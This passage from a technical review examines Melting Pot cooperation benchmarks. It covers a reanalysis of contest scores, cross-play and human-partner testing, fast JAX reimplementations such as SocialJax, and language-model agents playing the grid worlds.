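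Separate rankings wouldn't protect the bots either, because a team could top the Territory ranking by removing every bot it met. The proposal to measure welfare in several ways addresses this directly, but the organisers would still have to decide how to weigh the bots' losses against the tested agents' gains.

### Working back from scores to abilities

Tešić and colleagues used the contest data to estimate which abilities contributed to the scores. All five researchers had also worked on the contest report.

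The contest's 51 final scenarios had tags showing which of 16 *demands*, such as reciprocity, were present in each. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism always appeared together, as did teaching and sanctioning. Tešić and colleagues kept one tag from each of these two sets, which removed three. They dropped six more that did not correlate negatively with scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. Seven remained: time pressure, teaching, reciprocity, forgiveness, convention following, "prosocial newcomers" and "visitor", which marks scenarios in visitor mode.

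Tešić and colleagues then averaged the scores over blocks of five episodes, rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1, and fitted a *measurement layout* to each entry. This is a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each ability and narrows it using the scores. The model calculates an expected score by multiplying together one factor for each demand. The factor is the entry's ability if the demand is present and its *base chance* if the demand is absent. In the model, the block scores vary randomly around the expected score.

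The table uses their mean estimates for one of the winning team's entries and one from Team 4.

| | Winning team | Team 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Visitor ability | 0.974 | 0.508 |
| Convention-following ability | 0.570 | 0.700 |
| Reciprocity ability | 0.416 | 0.820 |
| **Expected score with no demands** | **0.29** | **0.23** |
| **Expected score with reciprocity only** | **0.14** | **0.23** |
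| **Expected score with all three demands above** | **0.11** | **0.13** |

If a scenario has none of the seven demands, every factor equals the base chance, so the winning entry's expected score is 0.837⁷ ≈ 0.29. If the scenario demands reciprocity, one factor drops to 0.416 and the expected score falls to 0.416 × 0.837⁶ ≈ 0.14. The Team 4 entry's score stays about the same, because its reciprocity estimate is about as high as its base chance. With all three demands, the winner's strength as a visitor offsets much of its weakness in reciprocity, and the two entries have nearly equal expected scores.

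Small differences in base chance matter because the model multiplies many factors. One of Team 11's entries has a base chance of 0.743, which gives an expected score of only about 0.125 in a scenario without demands.

Tešić and colleagues found that high-scoring entries had significantly higher base chances. But some low-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity, convention following and dealing with prosocial newcomers than some high-scoring ones. The researchers think it plausible that the leading entries, including several that learned, gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial ability.

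### Problems with the reanalysis

The choice of tags biases the analysis towards this conclusion. If the best entries had been very good at some form of cooperation and scored highly wherever it was needed, the tag for it would have correlated positively with scores, and Tešić and colleagues would have dropped it. The model would then have attributed the entries' success to their base chance, as if those scenarios had demanded nothing.

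Defence and flexibility were among the dropped tags. Trivedi and colleagues had kept both in earlier profiles, where the winning entry was very good at them. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that the dropped tags might represent important abilities, but say they had too little data to study them.

A high base chance is also hard to interpret. If a scenario has only one or two of the seven tags, the base chance supplies the other five or six factors. An entry that navigates or collects apples well will therefore get a high base chance, whether or not it cooperates. Tešić and colleagues mention general competence as an explanation, but the estimate cannot distinguish it from a deliberate focus on scenarios where cooperation was unnecessary.

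The winning entry's expected score rises from 0.29 to 0.33 when it is a visitor, because its visitor ability of 0.974 is higher than its base chance. So for this entry, the "visitor" tag does not behave like a demand.

Other tags are hard to separate from one another or from the games. An estimate labelled "time pressure" could just as well describe ostracism or partner choice, because the three tags cover the same scenarios. In the public scenarios, bots that reciprocate appear only in Clean Up and the prisoner's dilemma. The winner's low reciprocity estimate may therefore partly reflect its poor program for the prisoner's dilemma. The model has no term for the game, so it can't be used to estimate how much. Tešić and colleagues suggest adding such a term in future work.

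They also interpreted only the profiles of entries for which the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in held-back scores (R² > 0.25). This sensible precaution leaves out the entries whose success or failure the tags explain least. The check is also fairly easy to pass, because it tested predictions for new episodes of partly familiar scenarios, which is easier than predicting how an entry would do in a new scenario. Most entries had 16 blocks of episodes per scenario, or 816 in all, with 653 used for training and 163 for testing. Since 653 is not a multiple of 16, at least one scenario must have had blocks in both sets.

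The two entries in the table still differ in reciprocity by a large amount compared with the model's uncertainty. The 94% intervals are 0.38 to 0.45 for the winner and 0.74 to 0.91 for the Team 4 entry. The reanalysis therefore gives good reason to doubt that ranking entries by score also ranks them by prosocial ability, but it is much weaker evidence that the top teams succeeded by avoiding cooperation.

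### Whose return should count?

Agapiou and colleagues defend the focal return as a clear way to compare algorithms in every game in the suite, including zero-sum games. They recommend that anyone who wants to put agents to practical use also look at the bots' returns. Their position is reasonable if the question is which algorithm learns best, but it does not justify calling the result cooperative intelligence.

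The follow-up contest used different scenarios and a different score. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* describes the ideal scenario as one in which an agent does well if and only if it takes opportunities for mutual gain. The score depends on the proportion of agents in the group that play jointly cooperative strategies. The organisers also chose which demands to tag before the competition began, so the scores could not influence their choice.

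This brings the score much closer to the definition, but designers must decide in advance which strategies are cooperative. That is easy when workers choose whether to join a strike, but harder in a game like Clean Up, where an agent that eats while others clean may be free riding, or may be eating because the river already has enough cleaners.

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for mixed-motive games, addresses a related problem, which is that a published ranking of algorithms may depend on the benchmark's choice of reward. It trains each algorithm with three different rewards while keeping the game's payoffs the same. The agent's reward is its own payoff, a weighted combination that includes its partners' payoffs, or the group's average payoff. If the ranking changes with the reward, it depends on the choice of reward as well as the algorithms.

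The platform also includes 101 policies that never adapt, each of which cooperates at a fixed level from 0% to 100%. The best of these shows how high a return an agent can get while ignoring its partner. Melting Pot's two reference agents, the random agent and the exploiter, do not show this. An agent that scores well among unconditional cooperators may be defecting on everyone, and comparing it with a policy that always defects would make this obvious.

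### Can a few bots stand for strangers?

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) calls the choice of unfamiliar test partners a central issue and describes two approaches. One is to make the partners as diverse as possible, so that no particular agent has an advantage. The other is to use partners that matter in their own right, most obviously people.

Melting Pot's bots do not fully satisfy either standard. Their designers chose characters that seemed theoretically interesting, and nobody knows how often an agent would meet a grim reciprocator outside the suite. An average over scenarios therefore doesn't estimate how an agent would do with a typical stranger. The problem is worse when researchers use only a few bots. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* pairs the agent with a cooperator, a defector and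 a mixed bot in its Melting Pot test, for 100 episodes each. With 300 episodes, the result for these three partners should be quite precise, but it is very little evidence of how the agent would do with a fourth.

Melting Pot is more convincing as a way to find an agent's faults than as evidence that the agent is cooperative. An agent that keeps cooperating with a partner that always defects has a real weakness, however rare such partners are. A success is less informative, because it shows only that the agent can handle that kind of partner.

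Critics can also object that the bots don't learn during the test, so an agent only has to work out which fixed character it has met, and sometimes doesn't need to do even that. Dizdarević and colleagues answer a similar objection to their own test partners, which also stop learning before the test. They say these partners take the game's history into account and can therefore still respond to a player who uses an unexpected convention. The same is true of many Melting Pot bots.

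Replacing the partner without warning tests adaptation more directly. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) switches the partner's policy halfway through an episode and tracks the team's cumulative reward. An agent that identified its first partner and then stopped monitoring its behavior would fall behind after the switch. But this only tests whether the agent adapts to its partner, and leaves out partners who also learn from the agent.

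### Testing entries against each other

Instead of designing bots, testers can use *cross-play*, in which agents from separate training runs play together. For two trained pairs in a two-player game, the cross-play score is

XP(π₁, π₂) = ½ [J(π₁¹, π₂²) + J(π₂¹, π₁²)],

where J is the expected return and the superscripts show which of the two positions an agent fills. Each agent thus plays with the other pair's agent for the opposite position. If agents score much higher in self-play than in cross-play, they probably rely on arbitrary conventions.

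Researchers usually run the same training code several times with different random seeds and pair the resulting agents, which are only mildly unfamiliar to each other. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked whether more varied partners would change the result. They made 22 versions of Other-Play, the method that discourages arbitrary choices between symmetric options, by varying details such as the network and the learning-rate schedule. They trained each version with eight seeds and discarded the 11 versions that did badly in self-play.

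The remaining agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions, a difference well within the margin of error. This supports the usual practice, but only for one method in one cooperative game. All the agents also learned by the same basic method, so the study doesn't show how they would do with partners built on different principles.

Cross-play between contest entries would be a harder test. The 2023 contest never mixed agents from different teams, which is why private signals worked so well. In Territory, the winning team and team rookie used different opening moves to recognise teammates, so if their agents had met, each would probably have treated the other as an enemy. The 2024 contest added a cross-play round for its best entries.

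This kind of test has its own bias, because the result depends on who enters. Among entries that always defect, defecting is the best reply and a cooperative agent would finish last. Scores also change with each new entry, so cross-play cannot easily replace a fixed set of bots that researchers can use for years. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) avoids relying on any one kind of partner by reporting results for self-play, cross-play between seeds, cross-play between different methods, and play with both a learned imitation of human players and real people.

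### Playing with people

Scores from tests between AI agents may be a poor guide to what people want from a partner. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had AI agents play the card game Hanabi with each other, then had 241 people play with some of them. An agent's self-play and cross-play scores were only weak to moderate predictors of how much people liked it as a teammate. Even the score the person and agent achieved together was only a weak predictor.

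The AI-only scores also ranked agents differently. Of the agents that people played with, the one with the best self-play score earned 24.2 out of 25 with copies of itself but 13.5 with unrelated agents. A version of Other-Play earned 23.9 with copies of itself and 16.4 with unrelated agents. The researchers included it partly because people had rated it poorly in earlier work.

However, Siu and colleagues mainly studied preferences, and people may not prefer the teammate that helps them most. Hanabi players also all want the same outcome, so the study doesn't show whether Melting Pot scores would predict people's behaviour in a social dilemma.

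Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević and colleagues built artificial players that imitate people in Hanabi. They trained these players on more than 147,000 human games, first to copy people's moves and then to play better without straying far from human style. Researchers who register their experiment in advance can play 1,000 test games with the artificial players online, but cannot download them. This makes it harder to train on the test than in Melting Pot, whose bots come with the software. But all the human games came from one website whose players follow a shared set of conventions, so the imitations may be poor substitutes for people who play differently.

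*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test directly whether cross-play rankings hold with real people. Its planned study would have 100 people play alone and with four types of agent, and compare each person's results with their own baseline.

Using people as the unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot would be more realistic, but testers would still have to decide what to measure. A person who likes to defect might earn the most with an agent that always cooperates, and might also rate it highly. Neither the earnings nor the rating would show whether the agent is a good cooperator or merely easy to exploit.

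## Faster suites written in JAX

Training on Melting Pot is slow partly because the games run on ordinary processors (CPUs), while the agents' networks usually learn on graphics processors (GPUs). At every step, the system has to send what the players see to the networks and send their actions back. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that training takes either over 1,000 CPUs or a very long time. Several groups have therefore rewritten games of this kind in JAX, so that game and learner run together on one GPU. The new games are much faster, but most of the suites leave out either the unfamiliar co-players or the conflicts of interest that Melting Pot combines.

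### How JAX gains speed, and what it demands

JAX compiles Python functions into code for a GPU. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023), which introduced an early library of multi-agent games in JAX, lists two further advantages. The *vmap* operation turns a function that advances one copy of a game into one that advances thousands at once. The game and the learner also share the GPU's memory, so no time is spent copying data back and forth.

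In return, every copy has to perform the same operations on arrays of a fixed size. The program can't delete an eaten apple from a list, as it normally would, so the apple's cell stays in the array with a value that means "empty". A player who is out of the game also keeps its place, with a marker that cancels its actions. An ordinary "if" that depends on the state of the game doesn't work either, because two copies may need different branches at the same moment. Programs usually compute both branches and keep the result that applies.

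For example, a JAX version of Commons Harvest can count the apples near every cell, look up the chance of regrowth, draw a random number for each cell, and then discard the results for cells where no apple can grow. This would waste time on a CPU but adds little time on a GPU, which handles many cells at once.

Some games fit this scheme badly. Rutherford and colleagues mention games with a varying number of agents and games with very large observations.

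### What SocialJax contains

SocialJax has nine games adapted from Melting Pot 2.0: Coins, the three versions of Commons Harvest, Clean Up, Coop Mining, Mushrooms, Gift Refinement and the arena version of the prisoner's dilemma. Agents still see a window of 11 × 11 cells, but they receive it as a grid of numbers that stand for objects instead of an image of 88 × 88 pixels.

Some rules also differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator who meets a defector loses 1 point, compared with 0 in Melting Pot. Two to four players can mine gold together, whereas Melting Pot requires exactly two. Returns from the two suites are therefore not comparable, even in games with the same name.

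Most of the learning methods are versions of PPO. In *independent PPO* (IPPO), each agent learns from its own observations and from either its own reward or the group's. The suite also includes MAPPO, value decomposition and two methods that mix an agent's own reward with other players' rewards.

### How much faster it is

Guo and colleagues measured speed with agents that acted at random, on a machine with one Nvidia A100 GPU and 14 CPU cores. The table gives the total steps per second across all copies of the game.

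| Game | Melting Pot, 1 copy | SocialJax, 1 copy | 128 copies | 1,024 copies | 4,096 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12,000 | 2,000 | 260,000 | 1.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4,500 | 2,200 | 230,000 | 1.3 million | 2.7 million |
| Commons Harvest | 3,700 | 1,200 | 110,000 | 500,000 | 790,000 |
| Clean Up | 2,700 | 1,100 | 100,000 | 430,000 | 610,000 |

A single JAX copy runs slower than a single copy of the original, so the whole gain comes from running many copies at once. With 4,096 copies, Clean Up runs about 226 times as fast as one copy of the original. The test machine could have run 14 originals side by side, which would have reduced the advantage to about 16 times if each had kept its full speed.

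Training is reportedly at least 50 times as fast in SocialJax as in Melting Pot. A billion steps of training in Coins takes under three hours in SocialJax. Guo and colleagues put the same training in Melting Pot at about 150 hours with RLlib and 1,300 hours with Stable-Baselines3, two general-purpose reinforcement learning libraries for which Melting Pot provides example code. In Clean Up, SocialJax was roughly 50 to 140 times as fast.

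The researchers estimated how long the slower programs would take to run a billion steps from their steps per second, rather than running them in full. The appendix gives a wider range of speedups, from 30 to 800 times. Part of the speedup presumably comes from the smaller observations, since the researchers could not match the environments and networks. DeepMind never released the code behind its published results, so SocialJax cannot be compared with that code.

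The speed figures for Clean Up look wrong. Guo and colleagues report only a modest slowdown with 20 agents, but their figure for Clean Up with 20 agents is 1.3 million steps per second, more than twice the figure with seven. The two measurements probably differed in something besides the number of agents.

None of this casts much doubt on the practical benefit. DeepMind trained each of its agents for a billion steps, and a university group with one good GPU can now do the same in a social dilemma.

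### Checking that a game is a dilemma

Guo and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram for each game, as Hughes and colleagues had done for Clean Up. R_c and R_d again stand for the average returns of cooperators and defectors at a given number of cooperators. A game with N players is a social dilemma if it meets three conditions. Mutual cooperation must give a higher return than mutual defection, R_c(N) > R_d(0), and a higher return than being exploited, R_c(N) > R_c(0). Players must also have a motive to defect, which can be fear (when few others cooperate), greed (when many do) or both. R_c(0) is undefined because it is an average over no cooperators, so it is best read as R_c(1), the return of a lone cooperator.

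The cooperators in the diagrams are agents that trained on the group's reward, and the defectors are agents that trained on their own. In Clean Up, apples grew only if at least three of the seven players were cooperators. This fixes the left side of the diagram, and the greed that Guo and colleagues observed fixes the right side:

| Other players who cooperate | The remaining player cooperates | The remaining player defects |
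|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | too few cleaners, no apples | no apples |
| 2 | three cooperators, so apples grow | two cooperators, no apples |
| most or all | apples, but it spends time cleaning | apples, and it can eat all the time |

Both curves start at about zero. Cooperation is better when exactly two others cooperate, and defection is better once enough others cooperate. Clean Up therefore meets the first two conditions and shows greed, but not fear, because a player who defects when everyone else defects also earns nothing.

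The left side of the diagram also helps explain why selfish agents fail here. If nobody cleans, one agent that starts cleaning still gets no apples, so it has no reward to learn from. IPPO agents with individual rewards earned 0 in this game.

In Commons Harvest: Open, the incentive to defect comes from fear instead. A single defector can severely reduce everyone else's return by taking the last apple from patch after patch. But if all the others cooperate, a player does better by cooperating too.

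The diagram for Coins is harder to believe because it also shows only fear. If one player takes only coins of its own colour, the other should gain by taking coins of both colours. The agents' imperfect learning may be responsible. tzkwkblab's *SocialJax*, a copy of the suite's code, includes a warning that agents may not learn the best actions, so a diagram can show that a game is a dilemma but can't rule it out. The copy lists a tenth game, Territory, with a note that it may not be a social dilemma.

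### Measuring behaviour and mixing rewards

SocialJax also counts a relevant behaviour in each game, such as cleaning river tiles in Clean Up, mining gold in Coop Mining, collecting coins of the player's own colour in Coins and eating blue mushrooms in Mushrooms. In Clean Up, IPPO agents cleaned about 9 tiles with individual rewards and 110 with a common reward.

These counts are useful for interpreting returns, but a high count isn't always good. The measure in Commons Harvest is the number of apples left on the map, which is also high if agents hardly eat. This happened with *social value orientation* (SVO), a method that gives each agent a target for how reward should be divided between itself and others. If agent i receives rᵢ and the others receive r̄ on average, the division corresponds to an angle

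θ = arctan(r̄ / rᵢ),

and the agent learns from

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w · |θ_target − θ|,

where w sets the strength of the preference. A target of 0° is selfish, 45° aims for equal rewards and 90° is altruistic. If an agent earns 3 while the others average 1, its angle is about 18°, so it pays a penalty under a 45° target.

| Return by target angle | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
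| Coins | 12 | 60 | 160 | 162 | 162 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 80 | 69 | 68 | 238 | 255 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 0 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 |
| Gift Refinement | 104 | 105 | 105 | 107 | 228 |

An incentive to equalise rewards was enough in Coins but not in the other three games. In Clean Up, this may be because a group in which nobody has any apples is already equal. The altruistic setting did best in all nine games, but Guo and colleagues may have favoured it by choosing w at 90° and keeping that value for the other angles.

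The angle gets closest to the 90° target when the agent itself earns nothing. In Commons Harvest: Open, altruistic agents left about 38 apples on the map but had a return of 255, whereas IPPO agents with a common reward left 24 and had a return of 420.

*Reward exchange* is simpler. Each of the n agents keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

Uᵢ = s rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ.

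Guo and colleagues describe the settings by how much a point earned by another agent is worth to an agent, as a fraction of a point it earns itself. This ratio is 0 for purely individual rewards and 1 for a common reward. With seven players and a ratio of 0.5, a player that eats an apple keeps a quarter of a point and each of the others gets an eighth.

| Return by ratio | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
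|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

The result for Coins follows from the payoffs. An agent that takes its partner's coin earns 1 point and the partner loses 2, so at ratio q taking that coin is worth 1 − 2q relative to a coin of the agent's own colour. This value is positive when q is below 0.5 and zero at 0.5, where the return levels off.

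In Clean Up, agents trained with a ratio of 0.5 earned nearly twice as much as agents trained with a common reward, although both cleaned about the same number of tiles (107 and 110). The extra reward probably came from agents eating more diligently, which fits the lazy-agent explanation for the weaknesses of prosocial training. But the results at 0.5 varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 340.

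Gift Refinement needed a fully common reward, and even a ratio of 0.75 lost about a third of the return.

### Agents trained together are tested together

SocialJax provides fast substrates but no held-out co-players, so it lacks the part of Melting Pot that tests how agents cope with strangers. The paper describes no background population or test scenarios, and the documentation in tzkwkblab's copy of the code lists none. All the returns above come from agents that trained together, and in the main IPPO results those agents also share one network.

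This matters most for the methods that look best here. Agents with a common reward or an altruistic target could have the same weakness as the prosocial agents of 2021, which did well among themselves in Commons Harvest: Open but badly once greedy bots joined. An agent that values everyone's apples equally has no reason to stop a free rider from eating them, so a return of 420 among cooperators is no evidence that the group could still do well if a free rider joined.

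The Schelling diagrams mix agents from different training runs, but Guo and colleagues use them to describe the games, not to score the learning methods. The same procedure could properly test how agents cope with unfamiliar partners if somebody trained partners with many different target angles and exchange ratios, froze them and held some out for evaluation. Melting Pot's bots would need changes to be used this way, because they learned from images.

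Rutherford and colleagues do not supply held-out partners for the mixed-motive games in JaxMARL either. These include a two-player Coin Game and STORM, a set of games inspired by Melting Pot's "in the matrix" substrates. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, STORM runs at 15 million steps per second and the Coin Game at 40 million.

JaxMARL is best known for a speed-up of 12,500 times, measured across many training runs on one GPU at the same time. A single run was about 14 times as fast as with existing libraries. Parallel training is useful for research on cooperation because a group that can train hundreds of populations at once can measure how much its results depend on luck.

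### Suites that keep something back

*marl-jax* (Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar, 2023) keeps Melting Pot's games and bots and uses JAX only for the learners. Many CPU processes run the games and store what happens, while a separate process trains the networks on one or more GPUs. The games therefore run no faster than before, but agents still take the original test. The package also includes the first open-source version of OPRE.

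Agents' scores with the bots can differ greatly from their scores with each other. In Running with Scissors, OPRE and an actor-critic baseline both averaged 0 among themselves, because the game is zero-sum. Against the bots, OPRE scored higher than the baseline in all five scenarios, with 4.91 to the baseline's −7.10 in one of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the baseline scored higher in all ten scenarios. In Daycare, the same baseline agents earned 66 with each other, but less than 1 in two of the scenarios with bots and over 100 in the other two.

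*The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) holds out both maps and partners, whereas Melting Pot never tests agents on an unfamiliar map. Agents train in kitchens generated by a program and are then tested in kitchens designed by people. Here too, JAX requires fixed array sizes, so every kitchen has to be padded to the same height and width. The held-out partners come from two populations of 24 agents, with low, medium and high skill.

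Nearly every method failed in new kitchens, even with familiar partners. The best method, which uses a learned designer to create the training kitchens, had an average return of 13 in the five original Overcooked kitchens. That is less than one soup per episode, since a soup is worth 20 points. Agents trained in those five kitchens earned 217. Part of the gap arose because about a quarter of the randomly generated training kitchens were impossible to cook in.

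With the held-out partners, the best agent often did only slightly better than one that moved at random. This mostly confirms that the agent could not cook in those kitchens, because unlike its partners it had not trained there. The original kitchens may also be a weak test of coordination, since *OvercookedV2* concludes that they pose no meaningful challenge for agents meeting for the first time.

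*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) generates its training kitchens by rearranging the five original ones and discards any where cooking was impossible. Ruhdorfer and colleagues retrained the paper's agents and tested them on 32 other layouts. Their average return was 0.46, so training on variations of the original kitchens evidently did not prepare them for different ones.

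More suites with unfamiliar partners appeared in 2026:

- *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tests whether agents can adapt to a partner from what they observe during play, without changing their network. It uses *OvercookedV2* with two players and partners that stay the same. According to *JaxAHT* (2026), it holds out both partners and layouts.
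- Assistax offers assistive robotics tasks with a set of humanoid test partners, also according to *JaxAHT*.
- *JaxAHT* itself holds out partners in Hanabi, Overcooked and a food-gathering game. They include hand-written programs, trained agents and, for the last two games, imitations of people.

*JaxAHT* used the extra speed to try up to 140 settings for each method and task. It picked the best setting using partners that appeared in neither training nor the final test, which avoids tuning agents to the test. No method was best on every task. Methods that explicitly model the partner helped in Overcooked, where players need complementary roles, but made no difference or hurt performance in the other two games.

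To estimate the best possible return with each test partner, the researchers trained an agent with that partner alone. Agents trained with a variety of partners sometimes got higher returns, a problem Melting Pot also has with its exploiters. The researchers suggest starting the training from a generally capable agent instead, which might also give Melting Pot better upper reference values.

| Suite | Where the games run | Conflicting interests | Held out |
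|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues (SocialJax) | GPU | yes | nothing |
| Rutherford and colleagues (STORM, Coin Game) | GPU | yes | nothing |
| Mehta and colleagues (marl-jax, Melting Pot games) | CPU | yes | partners |
| Ruhdorfer and colleagues (Overcooked) | GPU | no | partners and maps |
| *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* | GPU | no | partners and maps |
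| *JaxAHT* | GPU | no | partners |

Of these suites, only marl-jax tests agents with strangers whose interests conflict with theirs, and it still depends on the slow games.

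## Language-model agents in the Melting Pot grid worlds

A large language model such as GPT-4 reads and writes text, but an agent in Melting Pot sees a small image and picks moves such as "turn left". To test a language model in these games, researchers have to write software that describes the world in words and carries out the model's decisions. They call this software, together with the model's prompts and memory, the *scaffold*. A language model can play without training in the substrate, because the prompt usually explains the rules.

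### From pixels to words and back

Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had trouble locating objects in a grid printed as symbols, so they wrote a sentence with coordinates for each object instead. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, tried several formats and got the best results from a list of coordinates for each kind of object. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), which compares people with GPT-4 agents in Commons Harvest, turns the view into a map of characters and then into a short description. *VS-Bench* (2025) avoids translating the grid into text by showing pictures to models that accept images. One of its games is a version of Coins on a five-by-five board. Games that take place entirely in text, such as those in Concordia, also need no translation.

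Cross and colleagues published an example of one full cycle in Running with Scissors, the rock, paper, scissors game. The agent stands at (21, 10), facing north. It has decided to play rock, so it needs yellow boxes.

1. Software cuts the image of the map into patches of 8 × 8 pixels, one per cell. It identifies each patch by comparing it with examples that the researchers labelled by hand, and leaves out whatever the agent cannot see.
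2. The prompt lists the objects in view, the objects the agent remembers (with the step at which it last saw each one) and the cells it can walk on. There are no yellow boxes in view.
3. GPT-4 reasons that it is at the edge of the map and is more likely to find boxes and its opponent near the centre. It outputs five commands, each of which moves it one cell to the west.
4. A path-finding algorithm called A* turns the commands into the game's own moves. It goes around walls and, where possible, around boxes of the wrong colour.

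GPT-4 never has to work out which way to turn or how to get past a wall. The list of walkable cells probably also reveals parts of the map that a reinforcement learning agent would have to explore.

### Guessing a partner's strategy

*Hypothetical Minds* is also the name of Cross and colleagues' agent. After each encounter, it tries to work out what kind of player it has just met:

1. It estimates what the opponent was holding, since inventories are hidden. Suppose it held three yellow boxes and one of each other colour, and lost 2.29 points. The opponent probably held mostly paper, for example five purple boxes and one of each other colour.
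2. It checks which of its earlier hypotheses about this opponent predicted that choice, and updates their scores.
3. It writes a new hypothesis, such as "always plays paper", after looking at the best of the old ones.
4. It predicts the opponent's next choice and decides what to collect in response.

Each hypothesis has a value V, which starts at 0. After each prediction it changes by

V ← V + 0.3 (r − V),

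where r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. Once V reaches 0.7, the agent relies on that hypothesis and stops generating new ones. Four correct predictions in a row take V to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. A single mistake then cuts it to 0.23, and even a hypothesis with the maximum value of 1 would drop to 0.4. The agent therefore reconsiders quickly when an opponent changes strategy, but also when a reliable hypothesis fails once by chance. When no hypothesis has reached 0.7, it acts on the newest.

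Cross and colleagues ran the agent for five episodes in each of 30 scenarios from the 2022 release. They compared it with three other GPT-4 agents that used the same action software. *ReAct* reasons before it acts, *Reflexion* also reviews how its last plan went, and *PlanReAct* first writes a high-level plan. PlanReAct differs from Hypothetical Minds mainly in that it doesn't form hypotheses. The researchers also trained a PPO agent for 100 million steps and took OPRE's scores from Agapiou and colleagues. The table shows the published returns averaged over each substrate's scenarios.

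| Substrate (number of scenarios) | Hypothetical Minds | Reflexion | ReAct | PlanReAct | PPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running with Scissors, two players (9) | 44.9 | 16.7 | 8.2 | 12.8 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Running with Scissors, eight players (8) | 14.3 | 2.7 | −1.9 | −2.2 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Collaborative Cooking: Asymmetric (3) | 518 | 365 | 288 | 384 | 110 | 40 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, two players (10) | 40.8 | 37.7 | 39.2 | 37.8 | 16.4 | 48.8 |

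The advantage was largest in two-player Running with Scissors, where Hypothetical Minds had the highest return in all nine scenarios. It did best against bots that stick to one choice. Another bot always plays the counter to its opponent's last choice, so the opponent has to keep changing to win. Hypothetical Minds earned 23.2 points against it, but PlanReAct earned 21.1 without any hypotheses. Hypothetical Minds also beat the gullible bot without using the feint that this bot is supposed to fall for. Cross and colleagues explain that the bot seldom scouts its opponent successfully and often just repeats itself.

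In the kitchen, the agent clearly outscored the others when its partner was skilled (628 points, against 403 for PlanReAct). With a partner that never moves, its lead over Reflexion was within the margin of error.

OPRE had the highest return in eight of the ten prisoner's dilemma scenarios. Cross and colleagues suggest that it collects objects more efficiently, while Hypothetical Minds, the language-model agent, often crosses the map for an object even when one is near its starting point. Hypothetical Minds did better with a tit-for-tat partner (52.5 to 37.4) and with a defector that starts cooperating once punished (42.1 to 38.7). In both cases, it helps to understand why the partner is defecting.

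The researchers then removed parts of the agent in two-player Running with Scissors. Scoring the hypotheses and showing the best ones to GPT-4 for refinement both helped. Much of the benefit came from keeping some old hypotheses instead of only the newest, though keeping more than three added little. A version without the step-by-step questions about the opponent struggled against fixed strategies. Against a bot that always played rock, for example, it wrote a long plan about staying flexible and unpredictable. The researchers also compared models in some of the games, and GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B.

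### Telling an agent to cooperate

Mosquera and colleagues asked whether language-model agents would cooperate in Commons Harvest, where apples stop growing back if players strip a patch. Their agents had separate modules for perceiving, planning, reflecting and acting, and a searchable long-term memory. GPT-4 chose the actions and GPT-3.5 did most of the other work. Agents could go to a position, explore, stay put or immobilise another player. The prompt explained how apples regrow but not how best to play.

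Three such agents played together under five conditions, with ten simulations for each. Some groups had no assigned personality. Others were told to be cooperative or selfish, with or without an explanation of what that meant in this game. The groups without a personality collected the most apples per player, followed by the selfish groups and then the cooperative groups.

Mosquera and colleagues attribute this mainly to fighting. The agents seemed to take the word "cooperative" to mean not attacking anyone, even where an attack was the only way to stop a player from destroying a patch. The instructions barely changed how often agents moved towards the last apple of a patch, which determines whether the patch survives.

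The researchers also put two language-model agents with two greedy bots from the official scenarios. The bots earned more, although in half of the simulations at least one agent did better than a bot. The setup differed slightly from the official test, since the map had only one patch of apples and the bots made one move for every two an agent made. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the bots or the agents took more of the last apples, so it is poor evidence that the agents showed more restraint.

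In another experiment, the researchers told all three agents that one of them, Pedro, was selfish. The other two then aimed 86% of their successful attacks at him. They could evidently use information they were given about a partner, but they did not have to discover it themselves.

### Current models and hidden rules

These experiments used models that are now several generations old. *OpenSocialJax* tests eight recent ones, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in variants of Clean Up and Commons Harvest with rules that the agents have to discover.

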